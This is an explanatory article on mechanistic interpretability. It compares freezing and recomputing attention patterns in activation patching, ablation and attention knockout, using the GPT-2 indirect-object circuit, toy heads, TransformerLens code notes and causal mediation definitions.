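# Freezing or recomputing attention patterns in activation patching and ablation

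## How attention heads work and how researchers intervene on them

Activation patching and ablation are methods for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs a trained model on some text, overwrites or deletes the output of one internal component, and measures how much the model's answer changes. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers apply them mostly to transformers, the architecture of today's large language models.

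In a transformer, an edit to one component changes the input to the components after it. Many of those are attention heads, which copy information from one word of the text to another. The words a head copies from depend on its input, so an edit can change both what a later head copies and where it copies from. Researchers can let both change, or they can keep the head's selection of words from the unedited run so that only the copied content changes. The two procedures can give quite different estimates of the same component's importance.

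### The residual stream

A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It first maps each token to a vector, called the embedding, and a stack of layers then updates the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each component reads the stream and adds its output to it.

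A layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several heads that run side by side, and the feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. With x for the stream that enters a layer, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the update in two lines:

x_mid = x + Σₕ headₕ(x)

x_out = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

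After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum (leaving aside a final rescaling), with one term for each head, each MLP and the embedding. Editing a head therefore changes the logits both directly, through that head's own term, and indirectly, by changing the input to later components and thus their terms.

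### One head in two steps

The first step settles where the head reads. At every position the head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine the weights, and values carry the content. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, compute the weights as

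A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where the rows of Q and K are the queries and keys at all positions and d is their length. The matrix A is the attention pattern. Its entry Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and a mask sets the weight on all later positions to zero, so that the model cannot read ahead. The division by √d keeps the scores moderate: for random queries and keys with entries of variance 1, the dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from.

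The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights in a row add up to 1 and each weight depends on every score in the row. For example, a head with scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three tokens has weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If an earlier edit lowers the first score to 0, all three weights become about 0.33. The combined weight on the second and third tokens rises from about a fifth to two thirds, although nothing at those tokens has changed.

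In the second step the head averages the values with these weights and passes the average through its output matrix W_O:

outᵢ = (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ) W_O, with vⱼ = xⱼ W_V

Experiments can separate the two steps. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, copies either the pattern or the whole head output from one run into another. In one design, the first run starts at the symbol C and has the record C→D, so its answer is D. The second run starts at A, has the records A→B and C→E, and answers B. Copying the pattern from the first run should make the second run read its own C record and answer E, whereas copying the output should carry over D. The paper concludes that patterns can steer which content a head selects while the values still come from the run being edited.

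An earlier component can influence a later head through three paths. The query and key paths change the later head's attention pattern, and the value path changes what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues treat the first two as different in kind from the third. When one head feeds the values of another, the pair acts like a single head with a combined attention pattern and a combined matrix, but the pair can't be reduced this way when one head changes where the other attends.

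### Linearity under a constant pattern

Write W_OV for the product of W_V and W_O, and suppose that an edit adds a vector δⱼ to what the head reads at position j. If the pattern stays constant, the head's output changes by exactly

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ δⱼ W_OV

This expression is linear in the edit. Twice the edit gives twice the change, and the changes from two separate edits add up. If the pattern also responds, moving from A to A + ΔA, the change has two further terms:

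Σⱼ ΔAᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV + Σⱼ ΔAᵢⱼ δⱼ W_OV

The first of these comes from a shift of attention across the old content, and the second from the shift and the new content together. Neither is linear in δ, because ΔA is computed with a softmax. *Tracr* (2023), a paper on compiling programs into transformers, describes the softmax as the only nonlinearity in a head. Strictly speaking, the scores are nonlinear too, because each is a product of two readings of the same stream. Both nonlinearities occur in computing the pattern, so holding the pattern constant removes them.

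Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment called the "freezing attention patterns" trick. A researcher runs the model once, records every attention pattern, then runs the model again with the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. However, their models had no MLPs, and their equations left out layer normalisation, which rescales the input to each block in modern transformers.

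MLPs and layer normalisation stay nonlinear in a full model, whether or not the attention patterns are frozen. An MLP multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies by a second matrix. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, which is linear, and then divides by their standard deviation, which is not. Ferrando and colleagues note that layer normalisation becomes affine (linear plus a constant) if one treats the standard deviation as a constant. A head with a constant pattern is thus linear in the normalised stream it reads, but linear in the residual stream only if the standard deviation is also constant.

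### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that lacks the information of interest. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines three common replacements. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input drawn at random.

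The replacement value affects the result of an ablation. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the model needed, from spoofing, in which the replacement carries misleading information that makes the model treat the text as a different one or puts it in a state that never occurred in training. To separate the two, they searched for the constant that does the least damage. On the task described below, for the median component, this constant caused 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resample ablation and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. They attribute the additional damage from the other methods to spoofing. A misleading value may also make later heads attend to the wrong tokens, so its effect may depend on whether attention patterns are frozen or recomputed.

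Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a chosen second input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations (the source run), and also runs it normally on the Colosseum prompt (the base run). In a third run, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation with the corresponding one from the source run, and observes how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the patch does not change what the model computes about English grammar or about locations in general.

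Patching tests different things depending on the direction of the copy. Noising copies activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt, and an effect shows that the activation was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt and tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two can give different results when either of two components is enough to produce the answer, because noising only one of them has no effect but denoising only one fully restores the answer.

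Researchers often measure the model's answer by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a specified wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it over probability, which can miss components that work against the correct answer. For denoising, they divide the change in logit difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

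By default, the model recomputes everything after the patch, so later attention heads form new patterns, though papers often don't mention this. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that a patch normally affects all components in later layers, and recent definitions match this. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), a patched run replaces the value at the chosen location and "the computation continues". *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) likewise overwrites the chosen activations and recomputes all the others.

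### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence on changing attention patterns comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is Mary, the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model's mean logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. Researchers have continued to use IOI as a test case. For example, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies it in small models without MLPs.

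Wang and colleagues ablated with mean values because zero ablation gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, since an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice. They averaged within each sentence template so that each position kept its grammatical role.

They found that the model solves the task in three stages. It detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it, and copies the other name. These stages involve 26 heads, which they located largely with path patching, a method that replaces an activation only along chosen paths. The table uses their notation, in which 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads both counted from zero.

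| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 3.0; less cleanly 0.10 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position into the stream |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9; less cleanly 5.8, 5.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers' queries away from John |
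| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of Mary |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little in a normal run and take over if the name movers are missing |

Two other heads, 2.2 and 4.11, mark each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction heads need this information in their keys. In general, an induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it can find that token only because an earlier head has marked it this way.

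The negative name movers depend on earlier heads in a similar way. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that, on general web text, head 10.7 attends back to tokens that earlier components already predict and lowers their logits. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. If the name movers stop predicting Mary, head 10.7 should attend less to that token. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

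The S-inhibition heads affect the output almost entirely by changing where later heads attend. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from source sentences in which Mary and John had swapped roles, then let the rest of the model recompute. The mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16 because the name movers now attended to the first "John" and copied it. The values at "Mary" and "John" had not changed, since the S-inhibition heads act at the last token and the mask prevents an edit there from reaching earlier positions. If the attention patterns had been frozen from the base run, the name movers would have kept copying "Mary", and most of the shift of more than six logits would not have been measured.

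Editing a model's activations raises the question of whether later heads should keep their old attention patterns or compute new ones. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the two options. They freeze every downstream pattern and count whatever part of the effect disappears as the part that runs through attention. Other researchers freeze patterns to keep that part out of their results, and many never consider it.

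## What exactly is held fixed

In interpretability papers, holding the rest of a model fixed can mean two different things. Li and Janson construct an ablated model by changing the value of one component and "holding fixed all other parts". They fix these parts as functions, so later components keep their weights, but their outputs change because they receive a different input. Wang and colleagues use "freezing" in a stricter sense. They edit an early activation and then overwrite a later one with the value it has on the same input without the edit, so the frozen component doesn't respond to the edit.

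A researcher can freeze a later head's attention pattern, its whole output, or neither, and can make similar choices for the surrounding MLPs and normalisation steps. The measured effect depends on all of these choices, but papers often report only some of them.

### From freezing nothing to freezing almost everything

The default is to freeze nothing. *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a fast approximation to activation patching, says the run "continues as normal" after the edit.

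In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) ablate a single head by replacing its output with zeros in the second run while keeping the saved attention patterns. They call this pattern-preserving ablation, as opposed to full ablation, which recomputes everything. In a model without MLPs, pattern-preserving ablation removes from the logits every term that contains the ablated head. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes the same two procedures and reports similar results from both in its experiments. This may not hold for other models and tasks, since even a single head can make the two results differ several-fold.

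The normalisation scale is still recomputed when only the attention patterns are frozen. Suppose removing a component lowers the standard deviation of the final residual stream by 10%. The last normalisation step then divides by a smaller number, so every remaining term in the logits grows by about 11%. Components that together contributed 3 to the logit difference now contribute 3.33, although none of their outputs changed. If the researcher also freezes the normalisation scale, these components still contribute 3.

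In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues freeze attention patterns and normalisation denominators to map how learned features inside a model influence one another. To test these maps, they perturb a feature while keeping the attention patterns from the unperturbed run. They also compute the perturbed MLP outputs once, at the start, and clamp the MLPs to those values up to a chosen layer. Within that range, a change in one MLP therefore can't cause further changes in the next, while MLPs beyond it respond normally. The clamped values differ from those in the unperturbed run only by the perturbation the researcher put in.

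Another option is to freeze a head's whole output, including its values. In one of the runs that make up path patching, Wang and colleagues hold every head except the sender at its base-run output and recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation. The sender's new output can then reach its destination through the residual stream or MLPs, but not through another head.

| Convention | Held at base-run values | Free to respond |
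|---|---|---|
| Recomputed patterns | Nothing after the edit | Everything after the edit |
| Frozen patterns | Later attention patterns | Values, MLPs, normalisation scales |
| Frozen patterns and scales | Later patterns and normalisation scales | Values, MLPs |
| Frozen patterns, scales and MLPs | Later patterns, scales and MLP outputs | Values |
| Frozen head outputs | Whole outputs of later heads | MLPs, normalisation scales |

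When patterns, scales and MLP outputs are all frozen, the logits are a linear function of the edit plus a constant. Under every other convention in the table, the output of at least one nonlinear step can still change, so doubling the edit does not necessarily double its effect.

### Which run, which heads and which positions

A frozen pattern comes from the base run, which uses the same prompt as the patched run but has no edit. The base run is the clean run in noising and the corrupted run in denoising, so frozen heads in denoising keep attending where they did on the corrupted prompt. Taking the patterns from the clean run in denoising would add a second patch. On the IOI task, that patch alone could restore part of the correct answer, because the patterns contain some of the information about which name to copy.

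Olsson and colleagues force all attention patterns in the model to their saved versions, but this makes a difference only in layers after the edited head's layer. Heads in earlier layers run before the edit. In GPT-2, the other heads in the same layer read the same input as the edited head, so their patterns wouldn't have changed either.

Because of the causal mask, an edit at position p can't affect earlier positions, so it leaves the rows before p unchanged in the attention patterns of later layers. An edit at the last token can change only the last row of each of these patterns. Freezing the last row of each name mover's pattern would thus be enough to block the S-inhibition heads' main effect.

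Researchers can also freeze a few chosen heads. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) sets the output of one head to zero while fixing four later heads at their clean-run outputs. Separate tests had picked out these four as receivers of the first head's signal. The study then computes a mediated fraction

M = 1 − (loss with the four heads frozen) / (loss with nothing frozen)

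where the loss is the fall in R², the share of variance that the model's predictions explain. M is 1 if freezing the four heads removes the whole effect of the ablation and 0 if it removes none. In the fifth of the data with the most dust attenuation, M was 0.030, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.064. As a control, the study froze four other heads from the same layers and obtained −0.041, meaning that the ablation did about 4% more damage with those heads frozen than with them free. Freezing thus changed the result slightly even for heads that the study had no reason to regard as mediators. A small mediated fraction is hard to interpret without such a control.

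### Three terms in the change of a head's output

The earlier formula for a head whose pattern responds to an edit has a shorter form. For one later head at one position, let A0 be its row of attention weights in the base run and V0 the values it can read, already multiplied by W_O. If an upstream edit changes these by dA and dV, the head's output changes by (A0 + dA)·(V0 + dV) − A0·V0, or

change = A0·dV + dA·V0 + dA·dV

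The first term comes from altered content, the second from shifted attention and the third from their interaction. The weights in a row sum to 1 before and after the edit, so the entries in each row of dA sum to zero, and moving attention between tokens with equal values has no effect. Only tokens whose weight and value have both changed contribute to the third term.

Recomputing the patterns keeps all three terms. Freezing them keeps only A0·dV, and freezing the head output keeps none. A researcher can isolate dA·V0 by inserting the edited run's pattern into the base run, which still has the old values. No single run isolates the interaction term, dA·dV, so the researcher has to subtract the other two terms from the total.

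The change dA can come from the head's queries, its keys or both. The effects of patching the queries and keys separately need not sum to the effect of patching both. For example, if a head's preference for one token over another is the product of a query strength and a key difference, halving either one halves the preference, but halving both cuts it to a quarter. The softmax adds a further nonlinearity.

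The three-term formula is exact for each head, but it doesn't carry over directly to a chain of heads. If the attention pattern of a layer-8 head changes, its output changes too, and this may change the values of a layer-10 head. The layer-10 head's dV includes this contribution when patterns are recomputed but not when they are frozen. The difference between a recomputed and a frozen run of the whole model therefore includes the attention changes in all later heads and their downstream effects.

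### A toy head

A head with only two tokens to choose from shows how far the conventions can diverge. Suppose that its output counts directly towards the logit difference, and that it attends to the correct name, with value +4, and the wrong name, with value −4. If the correct name's score exceeds the other by g, the softmax gives it the weight p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), and the output is

4p − 4(1 − p) = 4·tanh(g/2)

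At g = 0 the head splits its attention evenly and outputs 0. As g grows, its output approaches 4.

**Case 1.** An upstream head raises g from 0 to 2 through the query path and also adds 0.5 directly to the logit difference. The toy head then outputs 4·tanh(1) = 3.05. Removing the upstream head and recomputing the pattern returns g to 0 and lowers the logit difference by 3.05 + 0.5 = 3.55. With the pattern frozen, the toy head keeps attending to the correct name, so the logit difference falls by only 0.5. The S-inhibition heads likewise act on the name movers through the query path.

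In **case 2**, the toy head is a backup that splits its attention evenly in the base run. Ablating a different head, which contributes 3, raises the backup's g from 0 to 1. The backup then outputs 4·tanh(0.5) = 1.85, so the net loss is 1.15. With the backup's pattern frozen, it can't compensate, and the loss is the full 3. Freezing therefore makes the effect 2.6 times larger here, whereas it made the effect smaller in the first case.

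The values stayed the same in both cases, so freezing the toy head's whole output would give the same results as freezing its pattern.

**Case 3.** An edit lowers g from 2 to 0 and also lowers the correct name's value from 4 to 2. The weights go from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.5 and 0.5. The three terms are

A0·dV = 0.88 × (−2) = −1.76

dA·V0 = (−0.38 × 4) + (0.38 × (−4)) = −3.05

dA·dV = (−0.38) × (−2) = +0.76

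The results, computed from unrounded weights, sum to −4.05. This matches a direct calculation, in which the output falls from 3.05 to 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. The interaction is positive because the correct name lost value and attention at the same time, and a loss of value lowers the output less at a token that the head now attends to less.

| Loss of logit difference | Recomputed patterns | Frozen patterns | Frozen head output |
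|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 3.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Case 2 | 1.15 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Case 3 | 4.05 | 1.76 | 0 |

In Case 3, the share of the loss that runs through attention depends on how the researcher measures it. Subtracting the frozen result from the recomputed one, as Tanyel and Ayvaz do, gives 2.28, or 56% of the total, which includes the interaction between the pattern and the values. Inserting the new pattern while keeping the old values gives 3.05, or 75%. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the first changes the values before the pattern and the second changes the pattern before the values. Likewise, the loss through the value path is 1.76 under the old pattern but only 1 under the new one. A paper that reports a percentage "through attention" therefore needs to state the order, unless the interaction is small.

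### Replacing a pattern

Researchers freeze attention patterns after an edit elsewhere, but they also sometimes edit a pattern directly. They copy it from a source run with a different prompt, then either let every later head respond to the change or keep those heads frozen. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* uses such a copy to steer which record a model reads.

The replacement can be smaller than a whole pattern. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025), a listing of the patching module in an open-source interpretability library, includes code for copying a head's full pattern, one row of it or a single entry. A copied row is still valid because it sums to 1 in the source run, but copying a single entry generally leaves the new row with a different sum. If a researcher copies a weight of 0.79 into a row of three equal weights, the row sums to about 1.46,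 and the head's output grows regardless of which token it attends to most.

Patching queries, keys or values gives finer control, but each choice changes different terms in the attention computation. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), for instance, replaces key and value vectors together with those from another example. The head then computes a new pattern from the original queries and the new keys, and applies it to the new values. An effect may therefore come from the keys, the values or their interaction.

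### Cutting a single link

To test whether information moves directly from one token to another, researchers cut the attention link between them. They can cut it before or after the softmax, and the two cuts have different effects on the other links.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, cut links before the softmax, a method they call attention knockout. They set the score of the chosen link to minus infinity in every head of a layer. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the link gets no weight, and the softmax divides the remaining weights by their new, smaller total. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) writes the relation out for a mask M that is 0 on cut links and 1 elsewhere:

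new Aᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ / Σₖ Mᵢₖ Aᵢₖ

Cutting an attention link after the softmax multiplies the weights by the mask without dividing them by their new sum. For example, if a head has weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 on three tokens, cutting the first link after the softmax leaves 0, 0.11 and 0.11. Cutting it before the softmax gives 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which makes the weights on the other two tokens almost five times as large.

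The two cuts correspond to different ablations of the value that the link carries. Let a be the weight of the cut link, v the value at its token, and m the average of the other values, weighted by the attention they receive. The head's output changes by

−a·v if the cut comes after the softmax

a·(m − v) if it comes before

A cut after the softmax thus acts like zero ablation of that value, while a cut before the softmax acts like replacing it with the average of the other values the head reads. For the toy head at g = 2, cutting the link to the correct name after the softmax lowers the output from 3.05 to −0.48. Cutting it before the softmax sends all attention to the wrong name and lowers the output to −4. The second drop is twice as large as the first, and the difference comes from the wrong name, which the head had mostly ignored.

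Cutting an attention link has side effects whether the cut comes before or after the softmax. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that ordinary attention can't reduce all weights at once, because they must sum to 1. A cut after the softmax leaves a row that sums to less than 1, which never occurred in training, while a cut before it keeps the row valid but increases every other weight in it.

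The effect of the strengthened links depends on where the rest of the attention goes. Some heads attend mostly to the first token when they are inactive. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) trained small models to act only at a trigger token and found that at all other positions almost all the weight was on the first token. If most of a head's remaining attention is on such a token, a cut before the softmax moves most of the freed weight there. If the value at that token is also close to zero, cutting before or after the softmax gives nearly the same result. Cutting the link to the first token before the softmax is a much larger intervention, because if that link held 95% of the weight, every other weight grows twentyfold.

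Geva and colleagues applied knockout to prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They tested a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly. They blocked the last position from attending to chosen tokens over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. They concluded that information about the relation reaches the last position first, and information about the subject reaches it later.

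The order of the two peaks is good evidence for that sequence. The sizes of the drops are harder to interpret, because each knockout removed the blocked content and also raised the attention weights on everything else. Layers above the window then formed new attention patterns from the altered residual stream. The knockout also blocks only direct links to the last position, which could still get information about the subject from a token in between that had already copied it.

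*Represented Is Not Computed* uses the same kind of cut, with a score of −10⁹ instead of minus infinity, to block the positions that produce the answer from attending to one input digit. The paper describes all other attention links as unchanged. Their scores in the layer of the cut do stay the same, but renormalisation raises their weights.

If a researcher cuts every link in a row after the softmax, the head outputs zero for that row. Cutting them before the softmax leaves nothing to renormalise. *Not All Attention Is All You Need* (2021), which randomly drops attention scores during training, treats the result as equal weights of 1/n on all n tokens. Code that masks scores with a large negative number also produces equal weights, whereas minus infinity makes the softmax divide zero by zero. With equal weights, the head averages all the tokens the cut was meant to exclude, so it may copy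 more from some of them than it did before.

### Doing it in code

To freeze patterns, the code for the second run has to overwrite each new pattern after the softmax and before the multiplication with the values. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* shows how to record the patterns in TransformerLens. `run_with_cache` returns the logits and a dictionary of internal activations, in which `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` holds the first layer's patterns. To overwrite them, the researcher attaches hooks, functions that the library calls at named points in a run and that can change the activation there.

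The ready-made pattern function in TransformerLens copies patterns from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted prompt, one head and one row at a time, to measure how much each restores the answer. To freeze patterns instead, the researcher needs hooks on all later layers at once and a cache from the same prompt as the edited run. The order of dimensions is a likely source of mistakes because the library stores patterns by batch, head, reading position and source position, but queries, keys and values by batch, position and head.

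Many standard implementations of attention never store the full pattern, so a hook has nothing to overwrite. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists several versions, including FlashAttention-2, which saves time and memory by processing attention in small blocks within fast on-chip memory. The "eager" version computes the full matrix explicitly, and researchers can select it with the `attn_implementation` argument when loading the model.

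According to the forum thread *How to access raw attention logits?*, the option `output_attentions` returns attention weights from after the softmax, and getting the scores from before it requires hooks or modified library code. The returned weights are only a record, so changing them doesn't affect the model's output. Knockout before the softmax is easier to set up, since a researcher can often specify the links to cut in the attention mask.

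Stored patterns take up a lot of memory on long prompts because their size grows with the square of the prompt length. In GPT-2 small, the 144 heads produce 144 million attention weights for a 1,000-token prompt. Storing the base run's queries and keys instead takes about 18 million numbers. Writing these into the second run makes the softmax reproduce the base pattern, while the values still come from the edited stream. This also works with implementations that never write out the pattern, if hooks can reach the queries and keys.

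With either method, a run with frozen patterns and no edit should reproduce the base run's logits up to rounding error. If it doesn't, the stored patterns probably come from the wrong prompt or the hooks are in the wrong place.

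## Direct and indirect effects under each convention

In Case 3 of the toy head, shifted attention accounts for either 56% or 75% of the same loss, depending on the order of the calculation. The same problem arises in causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Freezing attention patterns is a form of mediation analysis with the patterns as the mediator. The statistical definitions specify what a run with frozen patterns measures and explain why two correct calculations can give different results.

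### The effects and the runs that measure them

Robins and Greenland introduced the main distinctions in 1992. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), first presented in 2001, gave definitions that also hold for nonlinear systems. In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The total effect of the drug includes the aspirin's effect. The drug's direct effect leaves out the change in aspirin intake, and its indirect effect comes only from that change.

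Let Y be the network's output metric, b the base run and e the edited run. M(b) and M(e) are the mediator's values in those runs, and Y(e, M(b)) is the metric when the edit is applied but the mediator is held at its base-run value.

| Effect | Formula | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(e) − Y(b) | The base run, and the edited run with everything recomputed |
| Natural direct | Y(e, M(b)) − Y(b) | The base run, and the edited run with the base run's mediator written in |
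| Natural indirect | Y(b, M(e)) − Y(b) | The base run, the edited run to record the mediator, and the base run again with that mediator written in |
| Path-specific | Y(e along chosen paths) − Y(b) | The base run, and an edited run in which all other links carry base-run values |

In a natural direct effect, the mediator keeps the value it has without the treatment. In a controlled direct effect, Y(e, m) − Y(b, m), the researcher chooses the mediator's value m. Pearl gives an example where the two differ: a patient takes aspirin only if treated, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the untreated patient takes no aspirin, but the controlled direct effect at a fixed dose of aspirin is nonzero. Freezing attention patterns at their base-run values gives a natural direct effect. Setting them in both runs to other values chosen by the researcher,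 such as equal weights on all tokens, gives a controlled direct effect.

Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because a doctor can't treat a patient and also observe how much aspirin the same patient would have taken without the treatment. Researchers can run a network on the same input repeatedly, with and without the edit, so they can measure every term in the table with a forward pass.

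### The attention pattern as a mediator

Let M be the set of all attention patterns in the layers after the edit. The natural direct effect is then the edit's effect with frozen patterns. Inserting the edited run's patterns into an otherwise unedited run gives the natural indirect effect. For a single later head that writes directly to the metric, the direct effect is the term A0·dV from the earlier formula, and the indirect effect is dA·V0. The definitions also apply to a chain of heads, because they compare whole runs.

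The effect with frozen patterns is also a path-specific effect. Pearl defines a path-specific effect by choosing which links in the causal graph may transmit a change. Every variable is then computed as usual, except that inputs arriving over the other links keep their reference values. To apply this to attention, draw each later head with separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. Block the query and key links, and leave all others open. Each later head then computes

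out = softmax(Q_b K_bᵀ / √d) V W_O

where Q_b and K_b come from the base run and V from the current one. The softmax term is the base-run pattern, so this run is identical to a run with frozen patterns. It transmits the edit along every path that never enters a later head through its queries or keys. A path through the values of five successive heads counts in full, but a path that enters the queries of even one head doesn't count at all.

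In statistics, an effect along only some paths can be impossible to estimate. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) gives the condition, which comes from Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. This happens when the treatment changes a variable that then affects the outcome through both an open path and a blocked one. Transformers have many such variables, because the residual stream at one token feeds both the keys and the values of later heads. A researcher can still compute the effect in a network by computing the keys from the base run's residual stream and the values from the edited run's. But the result may not be informative, because an unmodified model never runs in this mixed state.

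### Three meanings of "direct effect"

The size of a direct effect depends on which paths the researcher blocks, and interpretability papers block different ones.

In the narrowest sense, a component's direct effect is its own contribution to the logits. To measure it, a researcher applies the final normalisation, usually with the scale from the base run, and the unembedding matrix to the component's output, then takes the component's term in the logit difference. This excludes any effect the output has through later heads and MLPs. One procedure in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales each component's direct contribution to the logits. The paper's ablations change the residual stream, so they also remove the component's effect on all later layers.

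"Direct effect" has a wider meaning when researchers freeze the whole outputs of later heads, as Wang and colleagues do in path patching, because it then includes whatever passes through MLPs. If researchers freeze only some heads, it also includes whatever passes through the unfrozen ones. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* notes that the large effect remaining with four heads frozen could run through the MLPs, through many other heads with small contributions, or straight to the output.

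Freezing only the attention patterns gives the broadest of the three effects, as in the pattern-preserving ablation that *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* uses. This "direct" effect includes content that several later heads pass along through their values.

The difference is greatest for edits at earlier tokens. Only attention moves information between tokens, so if later head outputs are frozen, an edit before the last token can't affect the prediction, and its direct effect is exactly zero. If only the patterns are frozen, later heads can still copy the edited content to the last token, so the direct effect may be large.

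Suppose that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 4.6. Of this drop, 1.0 comes from the head's direct write to the logits, 0.4 passes only through later MLPs, 1.2 passes through the values of later heads, and 2.0 passes through their attention patterns. Assume also that these parts don't interact.

| Meaning of "direct effect" | Direct effect | Remainder | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|
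| Own write to the logits | 1.0 | 3.6 | 22% |
| Later head outputs frozen | 1.4 | 3.2 | 30% |
| Later patterns frozen | 2.6 | 2.0 | 57% |

All three shares come from the same ablation of the same head. A reader can't compare direct effects from two papers without knowing what each paper froze.

### Why the parts need not add up

The example above assumed that the parts sum to the total. In general they don't. Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so direct and indirect effects add up to the total. In a nonlinear system there is a remainder, the interaction:

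total = direct + indirect + interaction

interaction = Y(e) − Y(e, M(b)) − Y(b, M(e)) + Y(b)

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* interprets this term as the change in the treatment's effect when the mediator moves from its untreated to its treated value. When attention patterns are the mediator, the term is the frozen-pattern effect measured with the edited run's patterns minus the same effect measured with the base run's patterns.

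The total effect can come entirely from the interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example by Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

An attention head can come close to this. Suppose a head gives some token a weight of 0.02, and the values at all tokens are 0. An edit raises that token's value to 5 and also makes the head attend to it with a weight of 0.90, so the head's output rises by 4.5. With the pattern frozen, the output rises by only 0.1. Inserting the new pattern into the base run changes nothing, because the values there are still 0. The interaction between the new value and the new pattern accounts for the other 4.4. A researcher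 who used either method alone would conclude that the edit hardly mattered through the path tested, whether values or attention.

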